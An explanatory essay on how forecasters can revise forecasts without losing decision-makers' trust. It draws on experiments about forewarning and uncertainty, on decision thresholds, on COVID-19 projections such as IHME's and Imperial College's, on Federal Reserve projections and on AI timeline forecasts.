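# Explaining changed forecasts to decision-makers without losing their trust

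## What a forecast revision is and how it can cost trust

A forecast revision is a source's new forecast of an event it has already forecast. If a weather service predicts on Monday that four inches of snow will fall on Wednesday, and on Tuesday raises the figure to six, the second figure is a revision. Central banks revise their inflation projections, epidemiologists revise their estimates of next month's infections, and people who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) revise the year in which they expect machines to match human experts. Someone usually has to act on the forecast, for example by closing a school or ordering hospital beds.

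A school official who sees a snow forecast change from four inches to six might conclude that the forecaster is learning, since later runs of a weather model start from fresher data and are on average more accurate. The official might also conclude that the forecaster doesn't know and could say two inches tomorrow. Burgeno's (2022) psychology dissertation, *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust*, which used similar snow forecasts, has support for both interpretations. Her participants relied about ten times as heavily on the newer forecast as on the older one when they made their own estimates, but she also cites earlier work in which people took agreement between two estimates from one source as a sign of skill. The official may well use the new number and still think a little less of the forecaster.

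### The terms

A correction is a revision made because the earlier forecast contained a mistake. If the weather service's model gave six inches of snow on Monday but a clerk typed four, changing the forecast to six on Tuesday is a correction. If the model gave four on Monday and six on Tuesday because a colder air mass arrived overnight, the change is an ordinary revision. In both cases, the audience sees the forecast go from four inches to six.

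Consistency is the match between successive forecasts of the same event, and accuracy is the match between a forecast and the outcome. A service that predicts four inches on both days before seven inches fall has been consistent and inaccurate. One that goes from four to six before six inches fall has been inconsistent, and its last forecast was accurate. The audience can check consistency on Tuesday, but has to wait until Wednesday to check accuracy. Until then, consistency is the only part of the forecaster's performance on this storm that anyone can see, and it looks bad, because four and six cannot both be right. (Probabilities are kinder to the forecaster here. Neither a 30% chance of heavy snow nor a later 60% chance is refuted by what falls on one Wednesday.)

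A forecast of when an event will happen can be summarized by its median or its mode. The median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening, and the mode is the single most likely date. The two differ when the possible dates extend far into the future. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, and 10% in each of 2029 and 2030, with the remaining 45% spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, because the cumulative probability first passes 50% that year. A journalist who quotes the mode in spring and the median in autumn will report a three-year delay even though the forecaster has changed nothing.

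In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, already had a median of 2028 for the "intelligence explosion" that the scenario describes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept 2027 because it was still his mode and because moving the date would have been annoying. Months later, several newspapers compared the old mode with a newer median. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project (2026) called this comparison wrong but admitted that it had not displayed its old medians prominently.

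In *Trust in Risk Management*, a review of research on trust and risk, Earle (2010) distinguishes calculative trust from relational trust. Calculative trust rests on the other party's past behaviour or on constraints on their future behaviour. Relational trust rests on the relationship between the two parties and so, in practice, on what one believes the other's intentions and values to be. An official who has watched a forecaster miss three storms in a row has little calculative trust in her, while one who thinks she pads her snow totals to avoid blame lacks relational trust, however good her record.

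A revision can damage either kind of trust. Going from four inches to six reduces calculative trust if it looks like incompetence. It reduces relational trust if something other than the weather, such as a call from the mayor's office, seems to have changed the number. A forecaster can regain calculative trust by being right for a while. Being right does less to restore relational trust, because an audience that suspects her motives will want to know why the number changed. Most of the experimental evidence concerns only calculative trust. Undergraduates rating a fictitious weather company have no reason to question its motives. Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021) state in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions* that by trust they mean calculative trust, which reflects forecasters' past performance, abilities or knowledge, and Burgeno's dissertation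 uses the term the same way.

### When a revision changes a decision

A revision matters to a decision-maker if it would change what she does. In Burgeno's task, for example, participants advised schools on whether to close before a storm. They lost 2 points if they advised closing, for the make-up day. If they advised staying open, they lost 6 points when six or more inches of snow fell, for the dangerous roads, and none otherwise.

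If *p* is the probability of six or more inches, the school loses an average of 6 × *p* points by staying open and always loses 2 by closing. These are equal when *p* is one third, which is the decision threshold, the probability above which it is better to act. At a 30% chance, the average loss from staying open is 1.8 points, so the school should open, but at 40% it is 2.4, so the school should close.

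For any cost of protection *C* and any loss *L*, the rule is to act when the probability exceeds *C* divided by *L*. Palmer and Richardson (2014) give an example in *Decisions, decisions…!*, an article in the newsletter of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts: if protection costs a tenth of the loss, the user should act on any probability above 10%. The rule assumes that someone can put a number on the loss, that protection prevents all of it, and that the user wants the best average result over many decisions. A governor who will order only one coastal evacuation in a career may reasonably reject the last assumption.

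The size of a revision is a poor guide to its importance, because the decision changes only when the forecast crosses the threshold. If the chance of heavy snow rises from 10% to 30%, it triples, but the school stays open. A rise from 30% to 40% is half as large, but the school closes. Burgeno makes the same point with a six-inch threshold. A forecast that rises from three inches to five stays below it, while one that rises from four to six reaches it. Her fourth experiment used 130 pairs of forecasts adapted from the records of a snowstorm in February 2017. The second forecast differed from the first in 66 pairs, but the change crossed the six-inch line in only 21 of them. In the other 45, an official who went by inches alone would have noticed a change but had no reason to act on it.

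Readers who see only the inches can miss a change that matters, though. A forecast of five inches might carry a 40% chance of six or more, which at these costs is enough to close the school, so a revision from three inches to five could change the decision. Some of Burgeno's participants saw both figures, for example four inches with a 30% chance of six or more, which is just below the threshold for closing.

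Users also differ in their thresholds. Suppose the probability rises from 20% to 40%. The school, which acts at one third, changes its plan. A hospital that acts at 10% had already called in extra staff, and a shop that acts only at 50% still does nothing, so the revision matters in practice only to the school. The same applies to dates. A ministry that needs three years to set up a new regulator should care about the probability that the technology arrives within three years, which may barely change when a distant median shifts by two years.

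Burgeno's participants decided after they had seen both forecasts, so no revision came after they had committed. Real officials often have to commit earlier. An official who closes the schools on Monday at a 40% chance and hears on Tuesday that the chance is now 20% has spent the 2 points for nothing, even if each forecast was the best available that day. Much of the resentment that revisions provoke probably comes from people who had already acted on the earlier forecast, though the snow experiments were not designed to test that.

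### Storms, inflation, epidemics and AI

How far a forecaster can count on accuracy to make up for a revision varies by field.

| Field | When the outcome arrives | Does the forecast change the outcome? | How often revisions come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storms | Within days | Not measurably | Daily or faster |
| Inflation | Months to years | Yes, through spending and policy | Quarterly, at the US Federal Reserve |
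| Epidemics | Weeks, for forecasts of cases | Yes, through behaviour and restrictions | Close to real time during COVID-19 |
| AI timelines | Years, and only once | Possibly | Irregularly, lately about every quarter |

Weather forecasters have the easiest position. Closing a school doesn't affect whether it snows, and a forecaster who loses some trust on Tuesday over her forecast for Wednesday can regain it a day later. Over a winter, her audience can compare dozens of her forecasts with what fell.

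Some central bank forecasts take years to check. In September 2026, officials at the US Federal Reserve raised their median forecast of that year's inflation from 3.6% to 3.7%, as The Standard reported in *Fed policymakers forecast one more rate hike this year* (2026). (This median is the middle value among the officials' separate forecasts, which is different from a median date.) The public can check that figure within months. The officials also moved the forecast return to their 2% target back a year, to 2029, according to Hürriyet Daily News in *Fed signals another rate rise as inflation persists* (2026), and that will take years to check. The date moved by a full year because the forecast for 2028 rose by a tenth of a point, from 2.0% to 2.1%, according to The Standard, which put it just above the target.

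Inflation forecasts also affect inflation. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), a paper on predictions made by AI systems, gives the example of a prediction of inflation that changes what consumers do and thereby changes inflation. The Fed also affects inflation more directly, since the officials who forecast it set the interest rate, which they raised at the same September meeting. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because public predictions can defeat themselves. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), which cites him, is more hopeful and proves that a forecaster can always find predictions that influence the outcome and still pass strict statistical tests of validity. But such predictions can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events occur as often as forecast, and explain none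 of the variation in what happens, so passing the tests doesn't ensure that they help an official tell one year from another.

In epidemics the outcome comes quickly but is hard to interpret. According to *Future behaviours decision-making regarding travel avoidance during COVID-19 outbreaks*, reliable COVID-19 forecasts mostly covered new cases over the following weeks, partly because people's changing behaviour made longer forecasts difficult. In *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, Record and Pershing (2020) added such behaviour to a standard model that tracks how many people are susceptible, infected, and recovered or otherwise out of the epidemic. The simulated people cut their contacts in response to the peak being forecast at that moment. Infections peaked about 12% lower than in a population that never responds, compared with about 8% lower when people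 responded only to current infections. These percentages depend on parameters chosen for illustration and matter less than the mechanism, which is that people who act on a frightening forecast make it come out too high.

Record and Pershing point to Imperial College London's 2020 projections of millions of deaths if nobody practised social distancing. Governments acted, and the worst case did not happen. Anyone who had read the projections as unconditional predictions could then call them wrong. A later downward revision may be a sign that the original projection prompted effective action, but this is hard to explain to people who closed their businesses because of that projection.

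AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some named capability, and they have neither quick outcomes nor a steady supply of cases. The AI Futures Project has reconstructed Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches top human experts at almost everything. His median was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, but by January 2026 it was later again, at December 2030. The earliest figures are guesses from partial records. Even so, the median moved by some four decades, and because AGI has not yet arrived, we can't tell which forecast was closest.

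The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a nearer milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The update also mentioned a tentative plan to publish one every quarter, but the next came late, in August, and reported only slightly shorter timelines. A widely read forecast of this kind might itself attract investment or prompt regulation, though the size of these effects is unknown.

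The event will happen only once, so even its arrival will say little about how good the forecasts were. If it arrives in 2030, a forecaster who had given that year a 10% chance will not be obviously right or wrong. Forecasters can build a record on nearer questions, such as next year's test scores for AI models, and that helps a little, but someone who predicts test scores well may still judge the larger date poorly. For years, then, the audience has little to go on except how often the forecast changes, in which direction and with what explanation. A storm forecaster can answer a sceptic by being right within days, but someone who forecasts the 2030s has to keep a decision-maker's confidence through a dozen revisions before the outcome is known. That forecaster needs to know when a change loses trust and what to do about it.

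## Warning the audience in advance that the forecast will change

A forecaster can help protect her audience's trust by telling people, when she issues a forecast, that it will probably change and why. Psychologists call this forewarning. Most of the evidence on it comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when health authorities publicly changed their advice and projections several times within months. Many people felt unprepared for these changes. *Public views of coronavirus science and scientists* (Gooberman-Hill, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of 2,025 adults in England in November 2020. Around half thought that little or none of the uncertainty in the science had come across to the public.

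### Changed advice and a 98-word warning

Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021), in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, first checked whether changes in advice cost trust at all. In October 2020 they recruited 300 people online, 190 in Canada and 110 in the United States, and gave each of them four short passages on COVID-19. The topics were masks, infection from people without symptoms, physical distancing and the spread of the virus by children. Some participants read versions that stressed change, for example that officials had advised against masks months earlier and now recommended them. The rest read versions that stressed continuity, for example that officials had recommended masks months earlier and still did. (Both statements were true, of different months.)

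People who read about change rated the experts lower than people who read about continuity did. On seven-point scales, scientists scored 0.44 points lower for expertise and 0.36 lower for trustworthiness. Public health authorities scored 0.47 lower for expertise and 0.31 lower for trustworthiness, though the last difference narrowly missed statistical significance and could be due to chance. Intentions to get vaccinated did not differ, perhaps because more than 80% of participants already meant to. Canadians who read about change were less willing to download a contact-tracing app (2.41 on a five-point scale, against 3.16), but Americans showed no such difference. Every participant read about either change or continuity, so the researchers could not tell whether change had lowered the ratings or continuity had raised them.

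The fall in trustworthiness matters because a forecaster might expect a change of advice to damage only her reputation for skill. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, a German study, describes a pretest in which people read real statements by scientists that later proved mostly right or mostly wrong. Those who read the mostly wrong statements trusted science less, and rated both its integrity and its expertise lower (by 0.69 and 0.63 standard deviations). In the main experiment, though, the researchers found no evidence that lower trust changed people's intentions to protect their health. An audience may think worse of a forecaster and still act on her forecast, as most of Burgeno's participants seemed to do with snow forecasts.

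In their second study, Gretton and colleagues tested a warning. They pooled two online experiments from November and December 2020, with 1,399 American participants in all. Before the passages, some participants read a 98-word message, which the researchers presented as a comprehension task. They described science as a process of discovery in which the best available evidence may give way to something better, so that knowledge keeps "evolving and improving". They then asked readers to imagine being a public health authority who always follows the best available science. Such an authority's recommendations will change because the science does. With this message, readers can look for consistency in the authority's method when they can't find it in the advice.

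| Average rating of public health authorities (seven-point scale) | Advice unchanged | Advice changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, no warning | 5.17 | 4.80 |
| Trustworthiness, after the warning | 4.98 | 5.08 |
| Expertise, no warning | 5.30 | 4.91 |
| Expertise, after the warning | 5.01 | 5.09 |

Without the warning, reading about change lowered trustworthiness ratings by 0.37 points, about a quarter of the typical spread between people's ratings. With the warning, participants who read about change gave almost the same ratings as those who did not, and the small differences were well within chance. Vaccination intentions followed the same pattern in an exploratory analysis. Unwarned participants who read about change were slightly less willing to get vaccinated than those who did not (3.62 against 3.81 on a five-point scale), while warned participants showed no such drop.

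The result is less solid than the table makes it look. The researchers registered the two experiments in advance as separate studies and only later decided to pool them. When they first analysed the December experiment with the control variables they had planned, the effects often shrank or disappeared. They then found that the passages and the warning had changed one of those variables, people's reports of their own protective behaviour, and stopped controlling for it. This was reasonable, because controlling for something the treatment has changed can hide part of the treatment's effect, but they made the decision after seeing the data.

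The message also combined several devices (setting expectations, describing change as improvement, and taking the authority's point of view), so nobody can tell which worked. One hint is that warned participants found it slightly more acceptable for recommendations to change (5.89 against 5.70), but in the November experiment, which measured this, they were no more inclined to see changes in the science as a good thing. A forecaster who copies the message should probably aim to make revisions seem reasonable rather than welcome.

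An earlier British experiment found no benefit from warning people that guidance may change. In November 2018, as they report in *Shifting medical guidelines*, Lyons, Merola and Reifler showed 1,263 people either the familiar advice to finish a course of antibiotics or new advice to stop when they felt better. Half of the participants also read a caveat that medical evidence and guidance may change over time. The new advice raised people's intention to stop early by 19% of the scale. It did not harm the credibility of doctors or medical researchers, so the caveat had no loss of credibility to prevent. But the new advice also lowered people's stated willingness to follow other medical guidelines in future by 6% of the scale, and the caveat did not reduce that drop.

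The most likely reason is that people barely noticed the caveat. When Lyons and colleagues checked whether participants had taken it in, those who had read it answered much like those who hadn't. Gretton's participants saw the warning on its own, before anything else, and expected to be quizzed on it. A line at the foot of a forecast bulletin saying that all projections are subject to revision is much closer to the British caveat than to Gretton's message.

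A larger American experiment from May 2022 is more encouraging, though it measured something slightly different. *Sustaining positive perceptions of science in the face of conflicting health information* (2023) reports that some of the 1,604 adults in the study received one of three messages about how scientific discovery works before seeing conflicting health information. One message used an analogy, one used personal testimony, and one prepared readers for faulty arguments against science. All three left people with a more positive view of science and less inclined to argue with it than a group that saw only the conflicting information. The testimonial did slightly better than the others. However, these outcomes are close to what the messages said, and someone who has just read that science corrects itself will probably agree a minute later that it does. Keeping her trust in a particular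 agency after its third reversal is a harder test, and the paper calls for studies with repeated messages and repeated conflicts.

### The cost when nothing changes

The table's left-hand column shows the results where the advice had not changed. There, people who had read the warning rated the authorities' expertise lower (5.01) than those who had not (5.30). Their ratings of trustworthiness were also lower (4.98 against 5.17), but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Expertise ratings may have fallen because readers who had just learned that good advice keeps up with the evidence wondered why this advice had not changed. Gretton and colleagues suggest that communicators should describe change in positive terms only when the guidance is changing.

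A health official who is about to announce a reversal can easily follow that suggestion, but a forecaster on Monday has to decide whether to warn without knowing if she will revise on Tuesday. The averages in the table give a rough idea of when a warning helps. If she warns and then revises, her rated expertise is 0.18 points higher than without the warning (5.09 instead of 4.91). If she warns and doesn't revise, it is 0.29 lower (5.01 instead of 5.30). A warning therefore raises her expertise rating on average only if the probability that she revises exceeds about 62%. For trustworthiness, the gain is 0.28 and the loss 0.19, so the threshold is about 40%. Chance could have shifted the differences behind both thresholds considerably in either direction, and the data come only from Americans surveyed in 2020. Still, the thresholds show that the case for a warning depends on how often one revises.

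The snow forecasts that Burgeno adapted changed about half the time, which falls between the two thresholds. By that measure, a warning before each storm would make the forecaster seem slightly more trustworthy but slightly less expert. A consultant who writes a single report and never updates it has no reason to dwell on future changes. US Federal Reserve officials publish new projections every quarter, and over a year at least one figure is almost sure to change. The same is true of AI timelines. A warning is unlikely to hurt these forecasters, because it does harm when the forecast stays the same, and theirs rarely does.

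A forecaster who leaves her number unchanged may also be able to reduce this drawback by adding that she reviewed the week's new data and found no reason to change it. The audience would then see the process that the warning described, even though the forecast stayed the same. In Gretton's experiments, readers of the passages about continuity learned only that the advice was the same as before. None of these experiments tested the added explanation.

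A forecaster could also save the warning until the forecast changes. By late 2020, Gretton's participants had already lived through the changes in advice that the passages described, yet the warning still worked when it came before a reminder of the change, several months after the change itself. As the researchers point out, this is good news for communicators who missed their chance to warn. But nobody in the experiment received a warning and then met the revision weeks later, as a minister would who hears a forecast in spring and its replacement in autumn. It is unknown whether the minister would still remember the warning by then.

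### The warning from someone with an interest in it

If an official changes the advice and explains at the same time that good advice changes, people may discount the explanation as a "mere excuse". Gretton and colleagues point out that their participants heard the warning from researchers, who had nothing to defend. They suggest that one communicator give the warning and another the new guidance. In a ministry, an adviser who doesn't produce the forecasts could tell the minister how often they change, before the next one arrives.

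An early warning is harder to dismiss as an excuse, because the forecaster hasn't yet revised anything. But if the forecast then holds, the warning leaves her worse off than if she had said nothing. Waiting avoids that risk, since she never gives the warning if the forecast holds, though a late warning is less believable. For anyone who revises as regularly as the Federal Reserve, warning early seems clearly better.

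A general appeal to evolving science is also a problem because it could justify any change. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* notes that health authorities and governments did not always give candid reasons for changing their messages during the pandemic, and that people sometimes found those messages untruthful. More recently, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revised a public statement on vaccines in a way that many scientists reject. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, survey participants who read the revised statement trusted the agency less, whatever their political party. The CDC could have attached Gretton's 98 words to that revision too. An audience that suspects the speaker's motives, and so has lost what Earle calls relational trust, needs a reason to think that the change came from evidence, and the warning alone doesn't give one.

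Other people's statements also affect how an audience takes a forecast. *When guidance changes* (Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey, 2021) reports an online experiment with 1,900 Americans in early April 2020. Every participant saw the CDC's latest projection of coronavirus deaths. Some first read examples of President Trump playing down the threat, while others read neutral statements, and then both groups read statements in which he acknowledged it. Participants reminded of his earlier position adjusted their own estimates of the death toll less in response to the projection and reported less trust in the government, even though it was Trump who had changed his position and not the CDC.

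Gretton and colleagues observe that participants may have reacted to the downplaying itself, which clashed with what they already believed about the virus, rather than to the inconsistency. Either way, a forecaster inside a government should expect to lose the audience's trust when a politician reverses position, and warning people that her own forecasts will change won't prevent that.

Critics also affect trust, and the damage they do depends on who they are. Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. They varied who commented on the uncertainty in COVID-19 science and how, then measured trust in science and support for science-based policies. According to HealthExec, the uncertainty was openly acknowledged in some versions and put in context in others, while in others politicians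 used it as a weapon.

Criticism from leading Democrats undermined trust more than criticism from Republicans. Republican attacks on the models did not shift confidence in them or in science, according to HealthExec, apparently because the public expected them. Support from Republican governors who broke with their party did not shift confidence either, which complicates the idea that surprise matters most, since that support was also surprising. The experiments ran in May and June 2020, and Kriner told PsyPost that the science may have become more politicized within months. The results offer a modest lesson for forecasters. Criticism from people who usually support a forecaster can reduce trust in her more than criticism from her habitual opponents, so it makes sense to tell her supporters early that the forecast will change.

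### Sounding certain at first

A forecaster can also warn her audience that the number may move by giving a range in the first forecast and saying what she doesn't know. Forecasters often fear that this will make them less persuasive at first. Kreps and Kriner found that emphasizing the uncertainty in projections did erode trust in some contexts, and that downplaying it could raise support in the short term. But when the projections were later reversed, the gain could shrink, and trust in science could even fall. PsyPost reports that Kreps advised scientists to acknowledge that models simplify reality and to offer a best estimate "based on a lot of moving parts".

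*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a British experiment from November 2020, before the effectiveness of real COVID-19 vaccines had been widely publicized. The researchers asked 328 people to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. For one group, he confirmed that it was 60% effective and promised that restrictions would end. For the other, he put its effectiveness between 50% and 70%, explained that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and said only that he hoped restrictions might end. Both groups then read that, a week later, the most reliable research put the figure nearer to 40%.

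Before the bad news, the confident announcement produced practically the same trust in the representative and willingness to get vaccinated as the cautious one. Afterwards both groups trusted him less, but trust was about a third of a standard deviation lower in the group that had heard the confident version. That group's willingness to get vaccinated also fell more. The cautious announcement limited these losses even though the new figure of 40% lay outside its range of 50% to 70%.

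Batteux and colleagues changed the range, the reason for it, and the tone of the promises all at once, so the range alone may not have done much. The contradiction also came from outside research, so strictly this was not a revision. And the cautious announcement only reduced the loss, whereas Gretton's warning closed the gap entirely. Still, together with the reversals that Kreps and Kriner studied, the result gives a forecaster who will speak many times a good reason to accept sounding unsure. If she sounds certain, she may gain extra support once, but she risks losing trust at every later revision.

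### The IHME projections of spring 2020

The best-known American example of a repeatedly revised forecast came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. Its model was the main one used by the White House "and pretty much everyone else", according to a CNN report that the university reposted. IHME released its first projections on 26 March 2020. At the start of April it projected 93,531 American deaths from Covid-19 by early August. National Review reported that IHME cut the figure to 81,766 on Sunday 5 April and to 60,415 the following Wednesday, a fall of more than a third in four days.

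IHME raised its forecast of US COVID-19 deaths from 72,433 on 29 April to 134,475 on 4 May, according to The Jakarta Post's *Virus model sees near doubling of US deaths* (2020). About 68,000 Americans had already died by 4 May. On 10 May the forecast was 137,184.

IHME explained each revision when it made it or afterwards. When it cut its projections in April, it published a long account of what had changed, which National Review quoted. In notes that Manchester Ink Link reposted, it showed its old and new curves for Washington State side by side and argued that daily updates were critical for tracking the epidemic. For the first projections, the researchers had estimated the time from distancing measures to the peak using only Wuhan, because daily deaths had not yet peaked anywhere else. IHME could have told its audience in March that an estimate based on one city would change as soon as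 other places peaked.

The reception was mixed. National Review treated the model as a work in progress and reported the reasons for the cuts. On 20 April, after IHME cut its forecast by another 8,000 deaths, the conservative outlet Blaze Media called the model "erratic" in a headline and added the label "Can't be trusted". Its complaint was about inconsistency, since nobody could yet check the figure for August. The Jakarta Post noted that others had criticized the model as too optimistic. Scientists also had doubts. By mid-April the *Annals of Internal Medicine* had carried a critique whose title began "Caution Warranted", which Links Medicus listed alongside IHME's updates. No survey tracked trust in IHME from one release to the next, so these reactions can't show how much the revisions reduced trust, and some of the hostility would have come anyway.

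The published ranges would have prepared readers better than the headline numbers did. Before the cut of 5 April, IHME's range was 39,966 to 177,866 deaths, as Ross (2020) reported in *Researchers Lower Fatality Projections in Coronavirus Model Used by White House*. Every headline figure quoted above falls inside that range, including the two in May that looked like a reversal. On 5 April, IHME then narrowed the range to between 49,431 and 136,401. The 4 May figure falls just inside the narrower range, and the 10 May figure just outside it. Readers who looked only at the headline numbers saw projected deaths fall by a third and then more than double.

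The jump in May also shows how a warning can be too narrow. In its press release, IHME (2020) attributed the rise to growing mobility and the easing of distancing rules, and its director, Christopher Murray, blamed "premature relaxation" when he spoke to CNN. In the fuller notes, which WNC Times reposted, IHME attributed the rise to those changes combined with updates to its death model. Forecasters who warn only that the number will change with the epidemic leave people unprepared for changes caused by revisions to the model.

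### From health advice to forecasts

Most of this evidence concerns advice. When officials first advise against masks and then recommend them, at least one instruction was wrong, or wrong for its time. Forecasts stated as ranges or probabilities mostly avoid that contradiction, but the forecasts people remember are usually single numbers, which contradict each other as plainly as advice does. Rafkin and colleagues used a real projection, but the president had changed his position, not the forecaster. In Batteux's experiment the number changed, but the new one came from somebody else. None of these experiments compared people's responses to one forecaster's successive forecasts of the same event with and without an advance warning.

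It is also unclear whether the direction of the change affects trust. The message moved towards higher risk in Gretton's and Rafkin's experiments, as did the vaccine figure in Batteux's, and trust fell in all three. In the antibiotics experiment, where the new advice required less of patients, the experts kept their credibility. Gretton and colleagues suggest that people may forgive an authority who starts out cautious and then relaxes. The four experiments fit that idea, but they also differ in country, topic and year, and more than half of the antibiotics participants had already leaned towards the new view. IHME's April revisions lowered its forecast of deaths, and Blaze Media still criticised them.

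A forecaster's real audience also differs from an online panel. Gretton recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave them a dollar or less to rate officials they would never meet. A procurement officer who has followed a forecast for two years already knows that it changes, so she learns less from a warning. She may also have signed contracts because of the forecast, so a revision can have far more serious consequences for her than a change of opinion. The experiments did not measure the effects of this experience or reliance.

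A decision-maker's reaction to this warning probably also depends on what she already believes. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, propose that stated uncertainty lowers trust most among people whose beliefs the evidence supports. For example, an official who has been arguing for flood defences may trust a forecaster less if he predicts floods but adds that the forecast could change. She is also the person most likely to repeat the forecast without the caveat.

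These differences favour a more specific warning than the one Gretton tested. A weather service could tell schools that its snowfall forecast changes between Monday and Tuesday about half the time, and by how many inches. The audience could then see whether a later revision was of the usual size, and the forecaster would owe an explanation for a much larger one. A forecaster can also say in advance what would make her change her mind. Rochelle Walensky, then the director of the CDC, did something like this in February 2022, after the agency had gone from discouraging masks to recommending them, then to making them optional for vaccinated people, and then back again. *Evolving Face Mask Guidance During a Pandemic and Potential Harm* records that she told reporters, "None of us know what the future holds for us and for this virus." She added that the CDC wanted to give people a break from masks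 while infection levels were low and to be able to bring masks back if things got worse. If masks returned, anyone who remembered this could check whether infections had risen first.

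## Stating what the forecast depends on

When Walensky linked masks to infection levels, she told people what her advice depended on. Most forecasts also depend on assumptions. A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if stated assumptions hold, such as the number of deaths if schools stay open or the rate of inflation if interest rates stay where they are. People who repeat the forecast tend to leave out the assumptions, so if those later change, the forecaster appears to have changed her mind.

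### Two death tolls for Britain

On 16 March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which estimated how many people COVID-19 would kill under different policies. They simulated the spread of the virus among individuals in households, schools and workplaces, and expected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if there were no control measures and nobody changed their behaviour. The best policy for slowing the epidemic without stopping it would halve the toll, to about 250,000 according to the college's summary. The team preferred a stricter policy, suppression, which aims to make the epidemic shrink.

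On Monday 23 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a national lockdown. Two days later Neil Ferguson, the lead author, told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably not exceed about 20,000. The Washington Times (2020) called this a "startling turnaround". Reason (2020) reported that the Daily Wire, another American outlet, had claimed he was presenting drastically downgraded estimates. *Did a British Scientist Retract His Prediction*, a fact-check by The Dispatch, noted that many people on Twitter had begun to wonder whether one scientist's panic had caused the lockdown.

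Ferguson had not retracted anything. Reason reported that he told the committee his team had already estimated in the March report that a lockdown would probably keep deaths below about 20,000. Two days after its first story, The Washington Times reported his reply that the 500,000 figure was unchanged and applied only if nobody took steps against the virus.

| If Britain… | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
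| took no measures and nobody changed their behaviour | about 510,000 |
| isolated cases, quarantined their households and distanced the over-70s | about 250,000 |
| suppressed the epidemic with lockdowns | under about 20,000 |

All three rows could be right at once, because each assumes a different course and Britain could follow only one. The lockdown moved the country to the bottom row without changing the figures.

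Still, readers of those first stories could reasonably want to know how many people would die. Answering that takes a forecast without an "if", with a probability for each course of action as well as a death toll. Suppose a reader in mid-March thought suppression and no measures equally likely. Her expected toll was half of 20,000 plus half of 510,000, or 265,000 deaths. Once the lockdown was certain, it fell to 20,000, although none of the epidemiologists' figures had changed. The newspaper was right that the outlook had changed enormously, but it attributed the change to Ferguson rather than to the prime minister's decision.

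The way the team presented its results made the mistake easier to make. The summary at the front of the report contains neither 510,000 nor 20,000. The number people remembered, 510,000, is on page 7 and assumes no measures and no change in behaviour, which the team described as unlikely. The 20,000 also depended on more than a single lockdown. According to National Review, the estimates below 20,000 came from a model in which governments repeatedly lifted and reimposed lockdowns, and Ferguson and colleagues warned that strict measures might have to last 18 months or more, until there was a vaccine. Anyone who heard only "20,000 with a lockdown" could have expected a few weeks of lockdown to be enough.

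A real error came to light in June. After the lockdown began, Ferguson had predicted between 7,000 and 20,000 deaths, and that range proved too low even though Britain had locked down, as the forecast assumed. According to Science|Business' *Report on March 12 warned of up to 250,000 deaths*, he told MPs that the virus had been much further ahead in March than anyone realized. Nobody will ever know whether 510,000 deaths was a good estimate for doing nothing, because Britain never tried that. An audience can judge a conditional forecaster only under the conditions that actually occur, and under those Ferguson had forecast too few deaths, although his critics in March had accused him of forecasting too many.

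### When the forecaster controls the condition

Stating a forecast's conditions is more awkward for a central bank than it was for Ferguson, who didn't decide whether Britain locked down. A central bank sets the interest rate on which its inflation forecast partly depends. If it says inflation will return to 2% provided interest rates rise to 4%, listeners will reasonably assume it plans to raise them to 4%.

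Forward guidance is a central bank's statement about its own future interest rates. *The Stabilizing Effects of Publishing Strategic Central Bank Projections* (Ahrens, Lustenhouwer and Tettamanzi, 2022) gives economists' names for its two forms in a footnote. Delphic guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, is a forecast of the economy and the likely course of interest rates. Odyssean guidance commits the bank to a particular future policy, just as Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't act on a change of mind.

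Suppose a bank says in January that it expects to keep its rate at 1% for two years, and in June inflation jumps to 5%. The bank should now raise the rate if its January statement was a forecast, but doing so would break the statement if it was a commitment. One way to tell the two apart in January is to ask whether the bank would raise the rate if inflation came in three points higher than expected. If it would, the statement is a forecast.

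When interest rates are near zero and central banks can't cut them much further, they have a reason to commit to keeping them low. If people believe that rates will stay low even after prices pick up, they expect more inflation, which lowers the real cost of borrowing today. But this works only if people believe the bank will hold rates down when it would rather raise them. Every condition in the bank's statement weakens that belief, so the bank is tempted to speak vaguely, letting borrowers hear a promise now and pointing to the conditions later. A family that took out a mortgage because of the January statement will probably not care whether it was a promise or a conditional forecast.

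Listeners can also mistake a forecast for a commitment. The Standard's headline about the US Federal Reserve's projections reported that officials forecast one more rate rise, while Hürriyet Daily News wrote that the Fed "signals" one. "Signals" sounds like an intention, but the committee doesn't vote on the projections.

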